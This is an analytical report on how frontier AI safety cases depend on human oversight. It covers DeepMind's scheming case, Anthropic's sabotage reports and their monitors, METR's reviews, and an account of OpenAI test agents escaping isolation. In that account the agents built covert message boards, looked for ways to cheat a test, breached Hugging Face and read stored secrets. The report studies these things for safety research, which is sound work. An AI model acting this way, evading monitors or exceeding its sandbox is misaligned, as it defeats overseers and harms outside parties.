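# Frontier AI safety cases and the human procedures they depend on

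## Safety cases, human steps and the gap between procedure and practice

A safety case is an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, defence and the railways have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process in *Safety cases for frontier AI*: the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. The developer bears the burden of proof, and everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

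Many safety cases depend on human steps, which are actions that staff must take, such as reading an alert, reviewing code, calling the right manager or stopping a run. The safety case assumes that these steps reduce risk by a certain amount. A written procedure does not establish whether staff take them on an ordinary day, when they have many other things to do.

### A small argument taken apart

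Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through a small example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The details are hypothetical and they do not defend it as a strong argument, but it has all the usual parts of a safety case. Its top claim, which is part of a larger case about cyberattacks, is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. A claim is a statement that needs support from evidence or further claims, and this one is supported by three sub-claims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model down.

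Even if all three are true, the top claim does not follow, because a week could pass between one activity and the next. Barrett and colleagues therefore add the premise that staff carry out the activities in sequence, with no delay between them. The evidence for the emergency protocol is a successful test, which counts only on the assumption that it resembled real conditions. A defeater for this assumption is evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure.

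A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which draws on two decades of publications, gives the example of a drone whose miscalibrated battery monitor would undermine the claim that the battery holds enough charge to finish the flight. *Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) compares looking for defeaters in an argument to looking for hazards in a machine. Reviewers have to search for defeaters because people who write a case tend to notice whatever confirms it.

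Doubts can target a claim, its evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. In the shutdown example, the record of a real incident in which the takedown took ten days would contradict the claim (a rebutting defeater). Careless test records would make the evidence unreliable (an undermining defeater). If staff knew the date of the drill a month ahead, even perfect records would support no conclusion about a real emergency (an undercutting defeater).

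The announced drill also shows how to weigh evidence. One measure that Barrett and colleagues take from the assurance literature is the change in belief that the evidence produces, P(C|E) − P(C), where C is the claim and E the evidence. In an invented example, a reviewer starts out 50% confident that staff would cope with a real emergency. Staff who would cope pass an announced drill 95% of the time, but staff who would not cope still pass it 80% of the time, because they have prepared. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence only to about 54%. If the unready staff would pass an unannounced drill only 30% of the time, and the ready staff still 95%, a pass raises it to 76%. A written procedure is even weaker evidence, because a company is about as likely to have one whether or not anyone follows it.

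One weak component can greatly reduce confidence in a whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven independent components, all of them necessary, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95). If one of the seven is a human step that deserves only 80%, the product falls to about 77%. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values of such figures and recommend them for comparing arguments, so they should not be read as measurements of risk. In this example, the comparison shows that a developer would gain more from finding out whether people carry out the human step than from improving the six technical components.

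### From Windscale to frontier models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* and describe it as part of a change in regulation. Instead of checking compliance with fixed rules, regulators set goals and left operators to choose and justify how to meet them. Other British industries followed after disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

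A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan warned that safety cases can degenerate into a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues concede a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work, and say that industries have adopted them largely because they look sensible.

Frontier developers took up the idea in this state. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) announced a research programme on safety cases and pointed to two companies that had already written something like them into their policies. Anthropic's sketch of its rules for more dangerous future models included "affirmative cases". Google DeepMind called one of its levels of safeguards "safety case with red team validation". A red team is a group that tries to break the safeguards.

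Safety engineers have some criticisms of frontier AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the AI field adopted the term without much of the practice. In established industries, a safety case covers a system from early design to decommissioning, while frontier AI safety cases mostly justify a system at deployment. The objection is strong for claims about staff, because the team that reads alerts may be half the size six months later, or have three times as many alerts.

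### Where people enter the argument

In an illustrative sketch of what a frontier safety case might contain, Buhl and colleagues describe an AI assistant that will monitor activity and flag suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The description ends there. But a flag reduces risk only if the member of staff opens it, understands it, and then acts or passes it to someone who can, so the safety measure also depends on several unstated claims about human behaviour.

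The safety case also relies on engineers to catch dangerous faults in code written by an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools). An engineer reviews each change the agent proposes to the company's software before it is accepted. A single accepted change can do great damage, even when no AI is involved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the example of Knight Capital, whose erroneous code deployment in August 2012 sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

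Monitoring needs someone to read what it produces, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Escalation needs one person to decide that an oddity is worth someone else's time, and a second person to respond. Approving a deployment needs a decision-maker who has read the test results and is willing to refuse. Stopping a training run or an agent's working session needs someone who knows how to do it and is allowed to.

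All of these steps matter for internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model inside the company, often before releasing it or without releasing it at all. No customer or outside regulator is watching the model at that stage, so the people who could notice a problem are largely the same people who want to use the model to get their work done.

### Five ways for a step to fail

Suppose a monitor flags an agent at two in the morning for copying passwords its task did not require. The written procedure gives the on-call engineer fifteen minutes to read the alert, judge it and, if it looks serious, call the security lead, who can stop the run. This response can fail in at least five ways, which call for different evidence.

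The engineer may skip the step. Perhaps the queue is long, or she muted that channel after a week of false alarms.

The reviewer may also mark the alert as reviewed without looking at what the agent did, which leaves a complete but nearly worthless record. Even when everyone works in good faith, people can interpret a signature differently. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes aircraft maintenance in which supervisors take a sign-off to mean that the mechanic followed the applicable procedures, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite missing parts, missing tools and only half an hour on the ground. The aircraft may be sound, but the signature is poor evidence that the mechanic followed the procedures.

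The step can also fail by coming too late. The engineer reads the alert carefully at nine o'clock, but the passwords have already been in use for seven hours. The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the harm occurs, and Knight Capital's losses built up in less than an hour.

Wrong judgement is harder to see from outside because an engineer can follow the procedure exactly and still misjudge what happened. She might open the alert within five minutes, read everything, and wrongly conclude that the agent was doing routine maintenance.

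Finally, the engineer may read the alert promptly and correctly but be unable to act on it. She has no authority to stop the run, the security lead does not answer, and the product manager who does answer tells her to leave it until morning.

Gohar and colleagues list failure to follow procedures among the human errors that can defeat a safety argument, alongside bias and misreading of what a system is doing. For a human step in an AI company, the single defeater "staff may not follow the procedure" is too coarse, because different failures need different evidence and remedies. A log of when an engineer opened a file can rule out skipping and lateness, but it shows little about whether she understood the contents. Training may improve her judgement but will not give her the power to stop a run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight by researchers from several disciplines,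 makes a related distinction, separating overseers' knowledge, skills and motivation from time, resources and clear responsibilities. Skipped reviews, late reviews and reviews done only as a formality often have organisational causes, even when the log has one person's name on it. A safety case that proposes training as the remedy for all of them is therefore probably based on a wrong diagnosis.

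### Work as imagined and work as done

People suspected that work departs from written procedures long before AI. French-language ergonomics links this suspicion to the concept of activity, which it distinguishes from the task. The task is what the organisation prescribes, while the activity is what a particular person does to get it done, with tools that drift out of adjustment, material that varies and a body that tires. *Ergonomic Activity, theory and Methodology*, a talk by Béguin (2013), traces the concept of activity to a 1923 text by J. M. Lahy. Béguin calls the gap between task and activity unbridgeable because no designer can foresee all the circumstances workers will have to adjust to.

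The difference matters in practice because, as Béguin points out, a designer who believes that workers only pack goods will not provide the lighting they need for the quality checks they also make while packing. To find out what workers actually do, researchers in this tradition spend long hours analysing how they cope with variation on the shop floor, according to Daniellou (2005) in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*. Daniellou adds that they have had trouble explaining to foreign colleagues how this differs from ordinary task analysis.

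The English terms "work as imagined" and "work as done" became common through resilience engineering, the branch of safety science that studies how people and organisations keep systems working under varying and unexpected conditions. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines work as imagined as the assumptions, stated or not, that people hold about how work should be done, and work as done as how someone actually does it, in one case or routinely. He traces the distinction to a 1955 French book by Ombredane and Faverge, and credits Dekker with describing its part in the early discussions of resilience engineering.

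Hollnagel adds that everyone imagines their own work a little wrongly, but they notice by the end of the day and correct themselves. When people imagine work that others do at another time and place, they mostly don't get that correction. They also assume good conditions, such as enough time, working tools and a colleague who answers the phone. The writer of a safety case is in this position when describing what the night shift does with an alert.

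Dekker compares two models of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the best-thought-out way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. In the second, a procedure is a resource that people need skill to apply, and departing from it can sometimes be the safe course. Whichever model fits a given job better, it is hard to certify a human step once and for all, because on Dekker's account the gap between procedure and practice changes over time. After new technology arrives, practice can take a long time to settle, and it usually settles some way from the written rules. Rules written for the worst case do not fit most days, and each small departure that ends well becomes the baseline for the next. In a company that changes its models and tools every few months, practice may not settle at all.

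*Whose Work is it Anyway?*, a talk by the psychologist Steven Shorrock (2019), makes a finer division into four varieties of human work: as imagined, as prescribed, as done and as disclosed. For the alert at two in the morning, work as imagined is what the company's leadership believes will happen, and work as prescribed is the text of the procedure. Work as done is what happened that night, and work as disclosed is what the engineer tells an auditor a month later, perhaps with her manager in the room.

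A developer can obtain the written procedure in a minute and the engineer's account in an afternoon. But risk depends on work as done, which is the hardest of the four to find out about. What would justify a developer's claim in a safety case that a human step happens and works?

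## Documents: what developers' published safety arguments say about human oversight

Outsiders who want to check whether a company's staff carry out the human steps in a safety argument usually have to start with the company's publications. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published arguments that a particular model is safe to use internally. Both companies rely on employees to notice what the model does. Independent reviewers have examined both sets of arguments.

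### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has the right goals is very hard, so DeepMind made the easier argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were wrong.

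The argument has two branches, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which appeared in April 2026. DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. DeepMind also claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. With H for severe harm, S for "top human-level" stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument runs:

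- H → (S and A)
- not S, or not A
- therefore not H

The argument is valid, so any weakness must lie in its premises. DeepMind supports its claim about the capabilities Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. For the claim that a model would need top human-level stealth, it relies on a premise about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." Default oversight here means the ordinary checks a company applies to its employees.

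With the assumptions that the reviewers identified written in, the route from this premise to the stealth threshold looks like this:

1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.
2. The company will oversee its AI agents at least as closely as its employees.
3. AI agents are similar enough to employees for the same oversight to work on them.
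4. An AI agent would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.

This reasoning makes the pass mark for the model depend on an assumption about staff. It has some appeal, because large companies give thousands of people access to valuable systems and sabotage rarely brings a company down. But if code reviewers in fact catch only clumsy sabotage, a model with average human stealth might be dangerous even if it did worse than the best humans in a test. Better tests of the model would not fix this, because the mistake would be in the estimate of how much reviewers catch.

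DeepMind's top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, and it did not mention scheming. The reviewers understood DeepMind to have chosen this broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, human oversight is also the main protection against harms that involve no concealment, and a stealth test provides no evidence about those harms.

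### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped create. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the logic claim by claim, drew a model of the deployed system, worked out routes to harm and weighed the test results. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

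The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter confirmation bias among people who write safety cases. They still called the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for making the tests public, and noted that the company had been unusually open about possible defeaters. They also said the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind.

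The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and DeepMind was able to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from DeepMind. Working mostly from public documents, the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. This is a serious gap in an argument about default oversight, because the checks on a small research team may have little in common with the checks on the people who maintain Android.

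The reviewers found almost no evidence for the premise about people. DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but in the paper the reviewers found only a short paragraph about how well oversight of employees has worked in the past, with no formal threat model, worked example, case study or data. They concluded that the premise was an intuitive analogy.

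#### Two counter-examples

The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. Their examples included Knight Capital's faulty code deployment and the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, when a security company's faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful channel and the ordinary controls let a bad change through, without any need for stealth.

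Whether these cases refute the premise depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind's paper does not define. The reviewers set their own threshold, counting a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike meets that threshold, but Knight Capital, with losses of a little over $460 million, does not. In a separate 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", a description that probably fits neither case.

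If a check misses a harmful change that nobody tried to hide, there is little reason to expect it to catch one that somebody did. This weakens another possible defense of the premise, that both cases were accidents while the safety case is about deliberate sabotage.

The counter-examples show that the premise does not hold for every company, at least under the reviewers' definition of severe harm. It could still hold for Google, whose controls on new code may be much better than Knight Capital's were in 2012, but DeepMind would need evidence about Google to show that.

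#### The counter-case on human oversight

One of the three counter-cases is about unjustified reliance on human oversight. Its most basic objection is that DeepMind never describes the oversight. The paper does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene, whom they would call or how they would shut the model down. Without a stated review procedure, nobody can tell whether an engineer has skipped a review or done it too late.

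The reviewers also doubt that oversight designed for employees would work as well on AI agents. Agents act faster than people and can produce more than people can read. Many copies of one model have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so they may all fail in the same way. Companies have commercial reasons to check less, and staff tend to relax as they come to trust a system. The reviewers also cite familiar weaknesses of human overseers: automation bias (the habit of accepting what a machine suggests), alert fatigue, time pressure and susceptibility to manipulation.

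DeepMind's results support the last of these. In one of its stealth tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The reviewers caution that this test is a poor measure of stealth, because persuasion, speed or hurried users could explain the outcome. Those explanations are hardly reassuring about human oversight, though, since people who miss manipulation because they are in a hurry have still failed to catch it.

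This counter-case is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it challenges the support for the claim that oversight at Google works without trying to prove that oversight fails. The reviewers had no data on how Google's engineers review code, and they list human weaknesses without giving rates. Both sides therefore reason partly by analogy, but the developer has the burden of proof and could collect the data.

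DeepMind had anticipated several of the objections. Its paper acknowledges that oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of employees, especially if people have to review large volumes of AI-written code, and that economic incentives may also weaken oversight. It also acknowledges that an AI may act faster than a human, have more opportunities to cause harm, or have some superhuman skill that makes stealth unnecessary. DeepMind nevertheless expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

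They suggest two repairs. DeepMind could provide operational evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in realistic adversarial conditions, or it could limit the claim to an environment with specified oversight mechanisms and treat the safety case as inapplicable wherever those are missing. The second repair would take much less work, and an auditor would at least know what to look for, but it would not show that the mechanisms work.

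#### Harm without a scheming model

The reviewers also describe a route to harm in which the model has no bad intentions. A team starts by using AI for low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. The work is good, so the team gives the model more freedom and checks it less. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, and nobody understands the codebase well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. The reviewers consider this highly plausible without robust oversight.

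Dekker described the same drift in aviation. It is a problem for DeepMind's argument because oversight would get worse as the model improved. A safety case written when engineers still read every change could become wrong even if the written procedure stayed the same. DeepMind limited its argument to the model's immediate successors over about four months, but the reviewers point out that it did not tie this limit to any measurable condition. One obvious condition would be how much code engineers still read.

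### What Anthropic says its staff do

Anthropic has published much more detail about its internal practice. Its reports concern sabotage, meaning actions by a model inside an organisation, such as tampering with research or code, that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 as the company used it in summer 2025. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) writes that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, and that real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

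Both times Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that the models showed no sign of consistent dangerous goals and were not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It said the conclusion also depended on its safeguards, many of which are steps that people carry out.

The table sets out the main ones, mostly as they stood for Opus 4.6. The last column draws on Anthropic's published list of circumstances that would undermine its claims.

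| Human step | Who acts | Evidence given | What would show the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report strange behaviour | Any employee who uses the model | A statement that employees routinely do so | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into the model's behaviour in a risky setting |
| Approve an agent's commands and code changes | The employee running the agent | An admission that the check is weak and that most users approve code changes automatically | Nothing specific to this step |
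| Review code before it enters a shared codebase | Other staff | A reference to the company's security rules, with no catch rate | A model of similar ability gets a lasting backdoor into production code undetected |
| Read sessions that monitors have flagged | A researcher | Weekly counts, and tests of one of the automated monitors | Nothing specific to this step |
| Investigate strange behaviour | Staff who decide how much effort it deserves | None: Anthropic did not evaluate how well these investigations work | Nothing specific to this step |
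| Take part in critical safety and security research | Human experts | A statement that people frequently participate in and review the work | The model does nearly all of some critical function, and no expert routinely reviews it in enough depth |
| Approve access to model weights | A second employee | A description of the control | A model of similar ability proves able to take the weights out |

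The last column is the best feature of these reports, because few companies commit in advance to what would prove them wrong. Some of the conditions are still loose. For example, twenty-five people may be able to see what a model is doing without any of them looking. The condition on research depends on whether experts review the work deeply enough to spot serious problems "sufficiently often", but Anthropic gives no number. For three of the seven steps, Anthropic names no specific observation that would count against the claim.

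#### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a computer. By default the agent asks the user to approve unfamiliar commands, so in principle a person checks them before they run.

In both reports, Anthropic says that this check appears weak and that most users have set the agent to approve code changes and some simple commands automatically. In the Opus 4.6 report, it adds that a likely cause is that users have little reason to be careful, because the overwhelming majority of these reviews turn up nothing malicious. In the 2025 report, it says that some users approved changes automatically even while holding the kind of elevated permissions that require a second person's agreement.

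These descriptions are unusually frank about how people actually work, but they also create a problem for other parts of the argument. Anthropic expects informal monitoring by users to be especially effective against targeted sabotage of research, because researchers mostly work with the model interactively and can see its actions on the screen. Yet it also reports that employees increasingly let coding agents work autonomously. It says employees still skim or read much of what Claude Code writes, but gives no figures for how much they read or how many problems they catch.

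#### Reading what the monitors flag

Anthropic also uses AI models to monitor Claude Code. In the last step, a person reads what these models flag as suspicious. The reports give enough numbers to compare this human review in 2025 and 2026.

During Opus 4's first week of internal use, an older model reviewed over 95% of about 15,000 Claude Code sessions, and a researcher read the 50 or so that looked most suspicious. Later, a monitor checked 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Anthropic set the monitor's threshold to flag roughly ten of 50,000 actions a week, and a researcher reviewed those.

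For Opus 4.6, the monitor covered at least 10% of edits and commands and flagged about 10,000 items a week. This was too many for anyone to read closely, so a second model removed common false alarms and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 initial flags. The safety argument therefore depends on the filter and the summaries as well as on the researcher, even if the researcher chose the right transcripts to read.

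In Anthropic's tests, the monitor at the start of this chain caught 91% of 187 synthetic sessions containing subtle attacks, all 37 sessions in another set and 98% of 46 in a third. It also caught all five sessions that Anthropic had made by modifying real ones. Those five are the most realistic, but they are too few to tell a good monitor from a mediocre one, because a monitor that caught only 55% of such sessions would still catch all five about one time in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05).

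Anthropic did not test the filter in this evaluation, nor did it test the monitoring system from end to end. For a flagged session to lead to action, the filter has to keep it, the summary has to convey what was wrong and the researcher has to recognise the problem. If each of these steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of catching an attack that the monitor examines is 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The three 90% figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones, but they illustrate why the 91% can't be taken as the success rate of the whole process.

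#### Reporting and following up

In the 2025 report, Anthropic called ordinary interactive use, especially soon after a model's internal release, one of the main ways it would discover an attempt at sabotage. Employees can report problems by pressing a thumbs-down button or posting in an internal channel. The company says they do this routinely and are more inclined to do so in the first few days with a new model.

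Anthropic was more guarded in its next report. It said it had put only modest effort into evaluating how reliable human reports are, and was not confident that it would hear about every important kind of problem. Someone also has to investigate the problems that are reported, and staff are more likely to set up a well-resourced investigation for a major problem than for a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. That is a sensible way to spend time, but an early sign of sabotage might well look like such a failure. Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misalignment but concedes that they may miss subtler kinds.

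The company also reduced the credit, meaning the amount of risk reduction, that its safety case gave to some human involvement. In 2025 it rated its limited dependence on AI for safety research as a "moderate" protection against a model that deliberately underperforms, and estimated that such a model could at most triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard. For Opus 4.6 it changed the rating to "weak" and the estimate to at most quadruple, and it expected this protection to weaken further as AI agents took over more of the research. A safety case should change when working practices do. The ratings are still the company's judgements and are not based on any measurement of reviewers.

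### What METR could check

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report at the company's invitation. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. METR had far better access than DeepMind's reviewers had. It saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, put written questions to the company and spoke to staff.

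Most of METR's disagreements were about the model, such as whether it could hide bad goals without revealing them in its written reasoning. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. That difficulty probably depends on the company's precautions. None of the issues METR listed was about how well employees review code.

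METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's assessment depended, mainly about the model's training and behaviour. To test the answers, METR asked Anthropic to make them accessible to employees, who might notice a mistake. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the answers.

Anthropic agreed to the interviews and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview can't establish much. Even if a fifth of the relevant staff would have contradicted the company, METR had an 80% chance of picking someone who would not. With ten randomly chosen staff, the chance of hearing no contradiction would fall to about 11%.

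METR's written questions turned up an error. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead. The people who answered the checklist were mistaken about what their own company had done, and they corrected the answer only because METR asked again. A question about whether engineers read the code they approve could easily get a similarly mistaken answer.

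For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) again had access to non-public evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

After reviewing one company's argument, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026. It also obtained non-public information, such as how the companies use the models, and studied the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge.

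METR judged that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment. This does not mean that METR found one, and it does not measure how often staff miss things. But it counts against any safety case that assumes employees would notice, because METR could hardly have reached this conclusion if it had found human review and monitoring dependable enough to stop such a deployment at the outset. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's own assessment for Opus 4.6, which rated monitoring as only a weak protection against a persistent rogue deployment.

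### Why admissions count for more than assurances

Anthropic's statement that people review code before it enters a shared codebase is good evidence that the company intends them to. Employees and auditors can hold the company to it. Like any written procedure, though, the statement does little to show that anyone reads the code carefully, because a company with careless reviewers would be almost as likely to publish it.

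A developer's admission that oversight is weak deserves more weight than an assurance that it works. A company whose staff examined every change would have no reason to write that most of them approve changes automatically, so that statement shows that the check often does not happen in practice. These documents can justify giving a human step less credit, but they seldom justify giving it more.

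A company that discloses more gives its critics more to use, which creates an unfortunate incentive to disclose less. Reviewers can correct for this by not treating silence as reassurance. DeepMind's paper does not describe what engineers do, so the lack of an admission that they approve changes automatically gives a reader no grounds for thinking that DeepMind's oversight is better than Anthropic's.

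Anthropic says that neither its monitors nor its employees found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to one of the routes to catastrophe it had considered. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such actions they would have noticed, and Anthropic has not measured this for its employees. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and that it share them with reviewers.

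## Incident reports: what staff did before the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they exploited weaknesses in a shared software service to exchange messages, get online and look for ways to cheat on the test.

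OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. An incident report can therefore record what particular people did with a real warning, which a description of procedures can't. Most of the record comes from two OpenAI documents dated 26 August 2026: a 38-page technical report that reconstructs the events, and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Eight weeks of decisions

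| Date | What staff knew | Who could act | What they did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and there had been internet access that OpenAI did not allow | An internal team, though OpenAI does not say whether it could stop the run | Nothing that OpenAI reports | Unclear: a skipped escalation, wrong judgement or lack of authority |
| 27 June | An alert led back to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call response staff | Advised that the run need not stop | Wrong judgement |
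| 5 July | Someone or something had administrator control of the shared service | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline, then fixed and rebuilt it | Wrong judgement about what the agents' messages meant |
| 7 July | OpenAI had closed the flaws it knew about | OpenAI does not say | Resumed the evaluations | Wrong judgement or a skipped check |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Too late |

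The sighting in late May was the earliest chance to intervene, and OpenAI's technical report covers it in one sentence. OpenAI does not name the team that made the sighting or say whether the team told anyone. The remedy depends on whether the team reported the problem to a manager who ignored it, or the team itself thought the problem was a harmless oddity.

The delay had consequences that nobody could undo in July. OpenAI was still training the model that later drove the breach, and that model's agents could reach the message board and the internet during training. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over time.

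On 27 June the on-call staff did much of what a written procedure would require. They investigated an automated alert, traced it to the right evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board. Then they advised against stopping the run. A log of this response would look good because it would show that staff had opened, investigated and resolved the alert. Staff also appear to have missed that the agents had taken administrator control of the service the evening before, which responders discovered only on 5 July.

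Staff may have mistaken signs of hacking for a normal run because ExploitGym asks agents to hack things. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. Outsiders can therefore see that the judgement was wrong, but not whether the cause was inexperience, a long queue or pressure to finish the tests.

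Staff responded quickly to the break-in, taking the service offline on 5 July and telling its manufacturer about the flaw the next day. But the people leading the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May.

Information was lost between teams, which the five kinds of failure don't quite capture because they each describe one person or team at one step. A safety case could claim that staff investigate alerts and that leaders respond to security incidents, and both claims would have been true on 5 July. But it would also need to claim that leaders learn what earlier investigations found. Barrett and colleagues' shutdown example had a similar gap, because true claims about separate activities were not enough to show that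 the response would be timely.

OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC. They set up a new message board that afternoon. METR, working with the research group Redwood Research, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the main board by 13 July and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what they checked. The repairs it describes closed particular holes in the service but did not address the agents' readiness to look for new ones, which someone approving a restart would have needed to consider.

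The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July without anyone at OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained further control over OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI has since given responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause a run.

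### Safeguards that did not apply to the tests

OpenAI had deliberately run the evaluations without several safeguards that protect its commercial products:

- Classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work, were off.
- The agents did not have the instructions and surrounding software that steer a commercial model away from harmful actions. In a later experiment, adding these cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.
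- There was no "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI found afterwards that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

These evaluations also lacked monitors that read a model's written reasoning, though OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work.

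Switching off the classifiers made sense because a test cannot measure a model's maximum ability if another system blocks its attempts. The monitors can raise an alarm without changing the result, so this reason does not apply to them. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused on coding use, but does not explain why it left out a test designed to bring out dangerous behaviour.

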